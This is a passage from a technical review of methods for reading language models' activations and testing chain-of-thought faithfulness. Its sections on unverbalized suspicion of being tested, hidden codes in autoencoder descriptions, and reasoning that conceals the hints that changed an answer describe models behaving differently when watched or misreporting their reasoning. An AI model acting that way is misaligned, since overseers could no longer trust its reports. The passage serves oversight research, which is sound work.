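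The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In the example above, a verbalizer could write "cooking" for every text about law and "gardening" for every text about sport. Once the reconstructor had learned this code, the FVE would still be 0.64, and it would be the same with two strings of random letters. In practice, in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up.

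The warm start starts the two models with readable language, and a penalty on changes in the verbalizer's output distribution helps keep it readable. The writing still got worse during training, and the descriptions contain many false claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not see the text turn into a code in their main runs, but think it probably would with enough further training.

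A description can also have a high FVE but leave out information that matters for the model's behaviour, because FVE weights information only by its share of the variance. If the J-space holds less than 10 percent of the variance, a description could leave it out completely and still score 0.9.

### Choosing a method

The methods also differ in how much processing they add. A lens applies one linear map and the model's own output step, so a clear readout is evidence that the information is in a simple format. A verbalizer uses a whole language model, which can combine clues or guess, so even an accurate answer shows at most that the information was present. The Jacobian lens uses causal effects but averages them over other prompts. A word can appear in its readout without affecting the task at hand, as happened with the Spanish passages. Testing whether the model uses a state therefore still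 requires an intervention on the prompt in question.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Cost | Claim that the raw output bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | The model's weights | Ranked tokens | Almost none | Usable format |
| Jacobian lens | Gradients from 10 to 1,000 prompts | Ranked tokens | Moderate once per model, then almost none | Usable format |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many activations, then labels for the directions | A few active directions | High to train, low to run | Usable format, if the labels are right |
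| Patchscopes, SelfIE | A suitable prompt | Free text | No training, some text generation | Present, if the text is right |
| Activation oracle | Activations with known answers, and a question | An answer | High to train, text generation for every question | Present, if the answer is right |
| Natural language autoencoder | Many activations, and summaries for the warm start | A description of up to several paragraphs | High to train two models, text generation for every activation | Present, if the description is right |

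## Checking whether a description reports the model or the describer

Suppose a target model reads "Marie Curie was born in", and a verbalizer that receives the activation at the last token answers "Warsaw". This correct answer doesn't show that the target's internal state contained "Warsaw". The activation may only have revealed that the text mentions Marie Curie, and the verbalizer may have already known where she was born. If the question had been who the text is about, the verbalizer would only have needed to recover the input from the activation.

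Researchers usually want privileged information, which is available from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. To show that a verbalizer provides it, they have to rule out the other sources of a correct answer:

| Source | Control | Result that points to this source |
|---|---|---|
| The input text | Give an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question | The copy answers just as well |
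| Input text recovered from the activation | Reconstruct the text from the activation, then answer from the reconstruction | The reconstruction is as useful as the activation |
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | Teach the verbalizer and the target different facts | The answers match the verbalizer's facts |
| The target's own state | The same | The answers match the target's facts |

### Answering without the activation

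Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran the text-only control on a test that earlier papers had used as evidence for verbalization. It covers six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. One verbalizer was trained on LatentQA and received the activations of every token at one layer. The other was Patchscopes, which received a single activation. The share of correct answers was:

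| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained verbalizer | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method scored higher than the same model given the text. The Patchscopes scoring is also lenient, because the method inserts the activation at each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. The test therefore can't show that the verbalizers used the target's knowledge, though these results don't prove that they didn't.

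A verbalizer does not receive the input text, so Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, then gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama. With the activations of all tokens, Llama again averaged 0.64. With a single activation, it scored about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes when it had only one attempt per question. The activations therefore contain enough of the input to explain most of the verbalizers' success on this test.

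### When the two models know different facts

For the third control, Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target model on their biographies. In the first version, each person's attributes fitted the associations of their name, and the trained verbalizer named the right country for 72 percent of people. After they shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model, it named the right country for 3 percent. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, where even the countries and foods were imaginary, both methods scored zero on all six attributes.

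The zero is ambiguous because the target could output the imaginary facts when prompted but may not have retrieved them at the layers the verbalizer read. In a later version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 0.25, so there may have been little information for the verbalizer to read.

The reverse experiment gives clearer evidence. The verbalizer had learned the imaginary facts and the target had not, so there was nothing in the target to report. The trained verbalizer still averaged 0.27, compared with 0.24 when both models had learned the facts, so whether the target had learned them made no visible difference. Guessing among ten answers would give about 0.1. These experiments used question answering and models with about 8 billion parameters, and they did not include natural language autoencoders.

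Activation oracles have similar problems. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* gives the example of an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic when the words "modular arithmetic" appear just before the activation's position. The oracle may have read the uncertainty from the activation, or recovered the nearby words and added a plausible comment. In one of the post's experiments, on Chinese models, the oracle's answers were as good or better without an activation. Anyone who uses an oracle should run this no-activation control, since it is the easiest one available.

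Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for one such effect by asking "evaluation or deployment?" in both orders and averaging the results.

Neither an oracle's answer nor its failure to give one is conclusive evidence of what a model's activations carry. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an oracle exactly recovered up to 93 percent of the secret words that models had learned not to say. But oracles trained further on such a model's activations could start failing to name its secret word. According to a post on the same work, the word was still linearly decodable inside the oracle that failed to name it.

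### Descriptions that beat the text

Some evidence supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a prose excerpt or the native language of an essay's writer. They gave the model either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of the model's own activations at four to eight places in the text. For almost all 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

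The text-only baseline can't explain this result, because the same model did worse with the text. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was available in the input and isn't privileged in the strict sense. The result suggests that Qwen's activations carry information that its answers don't express. But the verbalizer may have learned to make such inferences itself, since its training began with descriptions written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Training a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions from the text would help to rule this out.

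Descriptions are less helpful for explaining behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, help predict if an edit to the prompt will change what a model does. None improved on predictions from the transcript alone. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions almost always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 percent of cases.

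### False descriptions that reconstruct well

In 2026, researchers tested how much good reconstruction guarantees by training two natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B. Both went through the usual warm start and reinforcement learning, but for one of them the team told Claude to write only false statements about the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged what share of each autoencoder's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

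| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims at the end (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations almost as well as the control even when 99.3 percent of its claims are implausible. Reinforcement learning nearly closed the gap in reconstruction, but it hardly made the false descriptions more accurate, and it made the ordinary ones less accurate.

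The researchers offer two explanations. The first is that a few true details account for most of the reconstructor's performance. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when instructed to write falsehoods. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last token, still reached 0.67. The second explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. For example, a passage about exercise machines produced a description of a book about exercise. The experiment with the final paragraph supports the first explanation, but the second is still a hypothesis.

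This experiment used one fairly small model and a training set of 20,000 documents, and even the ordinary autoencoder was much less accurate than Anthropic's. A more encouraging result from the same project was that when Claude ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps. Training seems to remove material that doesn't help reconstruction, but it gives little incentive to correct a false claim that does help.

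*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, and that a false description can be sufficient. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this on one released autoencoder, using its reconstructor to score how well descriptions matched an activation. The activation's own description scored higher than descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original scored higher only 60.2 percent of the time, which is about 1.5 standard errors above chance with 35 examples.

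Denamganaï also had another model paraphrase the descriptions, which barely affected the match, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues got a similar result by translating theirs into French. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the choice of words. It doesn't rule out a code in the meaning, such as always writing about cooking to mean law, because a paraphrase or a French translation would still be about cooking.

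A describer can also score well by quoting the input. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that reads the activations of 12 consecutive tokens. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, explained 64% of the variance, while the full variant explained about 80%. Measuring how many consecutive tokens the descriptions copy from the text is a quick check for input recovery.

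### Which claims to trust

Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance than the small Qwen one (0.61), but far more of its claims were accurate. About 64 percent of its claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28 percent of claims naming an entity and 24 percent of claims giving a specific detail. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description cited a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

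Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions at the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims recurring across tokens were more often true. They therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and give little weight to single details. However, recurrence is not independent confirmation, because the same verbalizer produces the descriptions from neighbouring activations that have much in common. On average, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims.

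All these figures are for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Reading the text can't confirm a claim such as "the model suspects a trick", which may be less accurate than a claim about the theme.

More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Their share stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that standard training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen proposes modelling the whole range of activations that fit a description, instead of a single reconstruction. Across three model families, this kept the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details.

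Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones directly. Doing this throughout training reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions, apparently by making them vaguer. For a notice about a Korean language event, the standard verbalizer named the wrong universities, while the supervised one described a "likely university setting". Adding the reward only for the last 50 steps improved accuracy with much less added vagueness. Anyone reporting a verbalizer's accuracy should therefore also report how specific its claims are.

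### Editing a description

An intervention can test a claim that has no ground truth. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the second line began, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model was planning this rhyme:

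1. Edit the description $z$ so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse", "habit" becomes "house" and "carrots" becomes "cheese".
2. Reconstruct an activation from each version and take the difference, $\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z)$.
3. Add this direction to the original activation at the line break only, scaled to a fraction $\alpha$ of the activation's length:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

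4. Let the model write the second line.

When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were garbled.

The edited description contains the word "mouse", so the direction might just make the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't name any answer. The system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the resulting direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered with a random direction. But the model's tendency to give even numbers in this setup is fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

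Even when steering succeeds, it doesn't show that the model normally relies on the state described. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, though it worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The difference between "mouse" and "rabbit" might also steer the model even if the original description was wrong about the plan. A useful control would be to make the same edit at a token where no plan should exist yet.

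### Measuring suspicion of being tested

A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such suspicion in descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations at 50 random tokens of each response. They flagged a response if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Nobody can observe the model's actual suspicion, so they made three changes that should raise or lower it, and checked whether the measure moved the right way:

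- **Tests and real use.** The measure exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of these the model never voiced any suspicion. Among 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, it flagged two (4 percent), both of them conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** The team computed a direction from a prompt that announces a test and a matched prompt that doesn't. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
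- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The three results agree, which is fairly good evidence that the measure responds to something related to suspicion. But the first and third changes also alter the text, so a verbalizer that recovered the text and judged for itself whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern. Some of the descriptions even name the benchmark. The steering result is harder to explain this way, especially the drop when the team subtracted the direction, which suggests that the ordinary activations already contained some of it.

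The results support a direction and not a calibrated probability. Suppose each description has a chance $p$ of mentioning a test, independently of the others. The chance of flagging the response is then

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

With $p$ at 0.1 percent this is 5 percent, and with $p$ at 1 percent it is 39 percent. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would have raised the second figure to 63 percent without any change in the model. A reading of 20 percent therefore doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20 percent likely, or that it suspects a test in a fifth of cases. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the measure was even lower than the share of responses that openly voiced suspicion, partly because a sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long response.

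The floor is uncertain too, because two flagged transcripts out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. An evaluation with a rate just above 5 percent may therefore not differ from ordinary use. Comparisons between conditions with equal token counts are more reliable than any single percentage.

### Models' reports about themselves

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise two objections to the simpler method of asking the model whether it thought it was being tested. The model could reread the transcript and reach a new conclusion, and a deceptive model could lie. The question of where a description comes from also arises when a model describes itself.

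*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain (privileged access), and the model must form a representation of its own state (second-order computation). A model that classifies a review as positive uses its internal states, but nobody would call that introspection.

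They first re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, in which a model is given sentences with labels computed from its own activations and then predicts the labels of new sentences. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings matched the model's accuracy. In a similar experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels record how strongly a model holds to a fact when the prompt contradicts it. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50 to 57 percent of the time, while the models were right 42 to 54 percent of the time.

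These classifiers show that a model could do the task without introspection, but they don't show that it does. Singh and colleagues also derived labels from an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. This is weaker evidence against introspection than it may seem, because a system that could introspect on meaningful states might still be unable to report an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers.

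The other experiment, by Lindsey, is designed to give the model privileged access. A researcher adds the direction for a concept to the model's activations in some trials, and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. Some Claude models reported some of the injections and rarely reported one when there was none. But an injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model could answer correctly by noticing only that something was odd.

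Singh and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with the concept but its activations are left unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial, but they also reported injected thoughts on the new ones. When the models could also answer "the prompt was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. The team could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used. They conclude that the existing evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models cannot introspect.

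Other studies have better controls for privileged access. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than another model with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using random weights for different features, and the models reported those weights accurately. But in the first study the model could have simulated its own answer, and in the second the models could have used stored knowledge about themselves.

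Accuracy alone can't show whether a model meets the second condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing its own state. To distinguish such a rule from self-monitoring, researchers need experiments in which the two would produce different reports, and evidence about the mechanism that produces the report.

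## Testing what a model's written reasoning contributes to its answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text resembles a report that a model gives about itself, but it becomes part of the model's input, so the answer can depend on it.

Researchers use the word "faithfulness" both for whether the answer depends on the model's written reasoning and for whether that reasoning reports what produced the answer. Suppose someone tells a model that Ben is 4 and Ann is 3 years older, and asks for Ann's age. The model may add the numbers internally before it writes anything, then write "4 + 3 = 7" and answer 7. The written reasoning is an accurate report, but if we delete it, the answer is still 7.

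Suppose the prompt also says that a professor thinks the answer is 12. The model writes "4 × 3 = 12" and answers 12. If we delete this text and the model goes back to 7, the answer depended on the text. But the text doesn't mention the professor, whose opinion led the model to multiply.

### Deleting, replacing and corrupting the text

A researcher can intervene on written reasoning simply by editing it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that do this:

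- Truncation: cut the reasoning off after each sentence, ask for the answer, and count how often it matches the original one. Frequent matches mean that the missing text made little difference.
- Added mistakes: have another model put an error into one sentence, delete everything after it, let the tested model write the rest, and ask for the answer.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with a string of dots. If accuracy is higher than with no text at all, the extra tokens help by giving the model more room to compute.
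- Paraphrase: have a model that hasn't seen the question reword the beginning of the reasoning, then let the tested model continue. If accuracy falls, the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. (The last sentences usually state the answer, so rewording the whole text would give it away.)

The team applied these tests to a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. These are some of the results for truncation and added mistakes, where 0 means that the answer never changed, wherever the team made the edit, and 0.5 means that it changed half the time on average:

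| Task | Truncation | Added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| Easy science questions (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Accuracy alone would have been a poor measure of how much the model's answers depended on its reasoning. Reasoning barely improved accuracy on the logic questions and reduced it on text completion, but it often changed the answer on both. Filler text never raised accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly lowered it, so the benefit of reasoning for this model doesn't seem to come from extra computation or from information hidden in the wording. The tests are still in use, and *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applies all four across languages.

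### Edits that predict a new answer

If a model does worse after an edit to its written reasoning, it may have followed the new text, or the edit may have disrupted its processing. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, gave a driving model incorrect reasoning about an unchanged scene. Its navigation score, an F1 score that penalises both missed and wrong commands, fell from 72.14 to 11.84 percent. The team needed random and irrelevant texts as controls to show that the content of the reasoning mattered, not just the presence of extra words.

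Editing a step in the model's written reasoning gives stronger evidence if we can predict one particular new answer. Suppose a prompt says that Dax's friend is Wug, Wug's boss is Blick and Fep's boss is Zorp, then asks for the boss of Dax's friend. The model writes "Step 1: Wug" and answers "Blick". We change the step to "Fep" and let the model continue. If it uses the step, it should answer "Zorp". If it ignores the step, it should still answer "Blick", and if the edit just confuses it, it could give any name. The edited reasoning doesn't contain "Zorp", so the model can't copy the answer from there and has to look up Fep's boss in the prompt.

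The same approach works for ordinary problems if the error is plausible and implies a wrong answer without stating it. In an example from Lanham and colleagues, 30 percent of an imaginary population owns a television, and 24 percent of those owners have at least four, so 7.2 percent of the population has at least four. When an edit changed the 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent, a figure that appeared nowhere in the edit. Inserting a sentence such as "the answer is clearly B" is a weaker test, because the model may repeat the letter.

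Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used problems that require two to six lookups among invented names. When they edited a step in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, the model gave the predicted new answer in 88.2 percent of 873 cases. They also used activation patching, replacing the activations at the step's tokens with those from a run in which the model had itself reached the other name. At layer 8 of 36, this produced the predicted answer in 76.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for patches at random positions. As expected, patches made after the model had answered changed nothing.

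They conclude that text editing overstates how often the model relies on its stated steps. However, the limits of patching may explain part of the gap. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt succeeded in only 83 percent of cases, and a patch at one layer leaves the original word visible in earlier layers. About a quarter of the edits must also have been to the last step, which states the answer, so the model could have succeeded there by copying.

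The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. Patching succeeded in 54.8 percent of cases overall, and the rate fell from 68.4 percent with two lookups to 29.7 percent with six. The larger model's rate stayed between 75 and 79 percent.

### Easy and hard tasks

Lanham and colleagues found that their 175-billion-parameter model relied less on its written reasoning than one with 13 billion parameters on seven of the eight tasks. Models also relied less on written reasoning for easy sums than for hard ones. A model that can get the answer without written reasoning has less need to use it.

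Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used forced continuation to study how task difficulty affects a model's reliance on its written reasoning. They altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there in the same turn, because a new turn would have let it start again from the question. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. For Gemma-2-9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of continuations on school maths problems, 22.3 percent on MMLU and 40.9 percent on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

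These figures are confounded, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers or operations in the maths problems but inserted wrong statements in the other two. They therefore added the missing combinations. The table shows how often the final answer was wrong:

| Edit | School maths (%) | Hard multi-step arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9 | 64.5 |
| Wrong statement in words | 6.5 | 18.6 |

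In their regression, difficulty accounts for 98.8 percent of the explained variation and the type of edit for 0.8 percent. This seems to understate the effect of the type of edit, which makes a difference of 46 points on hard arithmetic. Changing numbers also caused errors in under 20 percent of cases on two other hard tasks, where the numbers mattered less. The results within MMLU are better evidence for the effect of difficulty, because the format and edits were the same throughout but the error rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for global facts.

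The pattern across the three datasets also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, but not clearly in a model trained specifically for reasoning, where the rate was at most 16.8 percent. The rate for BBH is probably too high. When people checked a random sample by hand, it was 24 percent instead of 44, though still higher than for MMLU (15 percent) or school maths (0 percent).

One objection to all these tests is that the edited text is unnatural. Jia and Mu, for example, inserted some wrong statements that no model would write spontaneously. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking the replacement from the model's own reasoning about a slightly different question, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane did for their patches. An inserted error is also a realistic test for applications where models have to continue from text they didn't write, such as the output of a faulty tool.

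An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. The model may have ignored the error, or it may have read the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu had a language model judge which had happened. Depending on its instructions, the judge classified from 4.0 to 89.2 percent of the continuations that still reached the right answer as ignoring the error. Counting wrong final answers was much more reliable.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

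If an answer stays the same when the reasoning is deleted, it may already have been determined before the model wrote anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, trained probes to predict a model's eventual answer from the activation at the last token before the reasoning, using five models and four yes-or-no tasks. On three of the tasks, the probes' AUROC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 15 model-task pairs. On the fourth, logical deduction, where written reasoning generally helped most, the AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

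The probe may have worked out some of the answers itself from clues in the activation. But replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually gave the same answer without the text. Cox and colleagues also flipped many answers by adding the probe's direction to the activations, and flipped fewer by adding directions at right angles to it. In one case, the steered model justified its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. However, they added the probe's direction at every token after the prompt, so the flipped answers don't show that the earlier state had already fixed the answer.

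A model can also follow written reasoning it doesn't need. On a task about spotting anachronisms, misleading reasoning flipped more than half of every model's answers, though the models could usually give their original answers without any reasoning. Deleting the reasoning tests whether the model needs it. Substituting wrong reasoning tests whether it can override the answer the model would otherwise give, so a large effect is weak evidence that the model needed the original reasoning.

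Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer may still accurately describe how the model reached it, as in the example of Ann's age. Testing whether it does requires comparing the text with the model's internal computation.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find directions that were active at the answer position both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these shared directions lowered the probability of the direct answer far more than removing the same number of other active directions. Some of the important directions represented concepts that did not appear in the written reasoning. But both sets of activations come from the point where the model gives the same answer, so the shared directions may partly represent that answer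 rather than the steps that led to it.

### Hints and disclosure

To test whether the text reports what produced an answer, a researcher can supply a known cause:

1. Ask a question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as a user's opinion or a note in the metadata.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

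If 100 of 500 answers switch when a hint is added, and the written reasoning for 40 of those 100 acknowledges the hint, the disclosure rate is 40 percent. Repeating the question without the hint shows how many answers would have switched by chance.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Chen and colleagues had earlier found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Small differences between such rates mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 texts gave rates up to 12.9 points apart.

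The result also depends on which text the researcher reads, because reasoning models write a long reasoning section and then a separate answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55.4 percent of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user, and in 11.8 percent it mentioned the hint in neither. The study found mentions by searching for keywords, so a text counted as mentioning the hint may not say that the hint affected the answer.

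Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint inside the reasoning. They asked for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which included Einstein over 99 percent of the time. They then began the model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to avoid Einstein, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups have misused his name). Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left him out. These are the results for 50 such lists:

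| Model | Drop in lists with the expected item, extreme / plausible reason (points) | Disclosure, extreme reason (%) | Disclosure, plausible reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.3 / 56.1 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.7 / 92.7 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.8 / 85.7 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The lists depended heavily on the inserted text, but the models usually gave another explanation, such as that Einstein overshadows other scientists. This experiment tests the explanation given after the reasoning, since the reason already appears openly in the reasoning. Anyone repeating the experiment should check that the earlier reasoning is still in the model's input when the follow-up question is asked, because some chat formats remove it.

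### What an undisclosed hint shows

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. They tested three small models for which the hint test classed at least 80 percent of texts as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in the texts classed as unfaithful with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one.

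They present this as a disagreement between two measures of faithfulness, but both results can be right, as with the professor's hint about Ann's age. The ellipsis test measures whether the answer depends on the text, while the hint test measures whether the text discloses a cause of the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can carry part of the hint's influence to the answer. A simple check is to take reasoning the model wrote with the hint, paste it after the question without the hint, and see whether the model still gives the hinted answer.

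They also sampled many texts for each question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 percent for the other two models. More samples made little difference when the hint was in metadata or a visual pattern. They interpret the rise with more samples as a sign that the texts are incomplete. However, as with the 50 descriptions per response in the test for suspicion, more samples make at least one mention more likely even if the model doesn't change. If each text independently has a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will do so 81 percent of the time. The rise shows that the model can mention the hint, but it is weak evidence of how complete a typical text is.

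### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models reason in vectors instead of words. At each reasoning step, the model feeds an activation back in as its next input. Coconut and CODI are two methods for training such models. Coconut gradually replaces written reasoning with vectors, while CODI trains the model to match the internal states of one that reasons in words.

Researchers can still delete or replace these steps. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set each of six reasoning vectors to zero, one at a time. On school maths questions, this changed about 10 to 20 percent of answers or more in several models, but on common-sense questions it mostly changed under 10 percent. The effect varied from step to step. In models that reasoned in words, changing one step mainly affected the next, while in models that reasoned in vectors, it often skipped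 the next step and affected later ones. As with other zero ablations, the share of changed answers may be inflated because zeroing a vector can disrupt the model's processing in general.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removed all the vectors at once from versions of GPT-2 small. As a control, they trained a model with fixed learned inputs in place of the vectors it would have fed back to itself:

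| Model | Graph task, intact / removed (% correct) | School maths, intact / removed (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 / 97.8 | 35.7 / 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 / 80.0 | 41.8 / 25.6 |
| Control | 95.4 / 95.6 | 26.4 / 21.4 |

The vectors were unnecessary for following links in a graph but mattered for arithmetic. Patching gave a similar result. Restoring the vectors from the original run recovered none of the original output on the graph task, but restoring all of them together had a strong effect on arithmetic in both Coconut and CODI.

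Vectors can't be read as text, so researchers have to decode them to find out what information they carry. Earlier studies had decoded what looked like a search through several paths at once in Coconut, and intermediate results of calculations in CODI. Aswal and colleagues found the same search pattern in the control, which doesn't feed its own states back. Using the logit lens, they also decoded correct intermediate results more often from the control than from CODI. The decoded results therefore can't show that either pattern comes from reasoning in vectors.

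## Testing signals between a sender and a receiver

When one system produces a signal and another responds to it, the sender and the receiver need separate tests. To find out what makes the sender produce the signal, a researcher varies the sender's situation and checks whether the signal changes. To find out how the signal affects the receiver, the researcher changes the signal, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the receiver behaves differently. In a chain of thought, the same model is both sender and receiver, since it writes the text and then reads it.

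A signal can pass either test and fail the other. The readings of a weather station that nobody consults depend on the weather but affect no one. A coin toss before a football match determines which team kicks off but carries no information about the teams.

### Playing a call without its cause

Biologists faced this problem when studying animal alarm calls. Vervet monkeys give different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and nearby monkeys respond differently to each call. But the nearby monkeys may have seen the predator themselves. In a playback experiment, researchers record a call and play it from a hidden speaker when its usual cause is absent.

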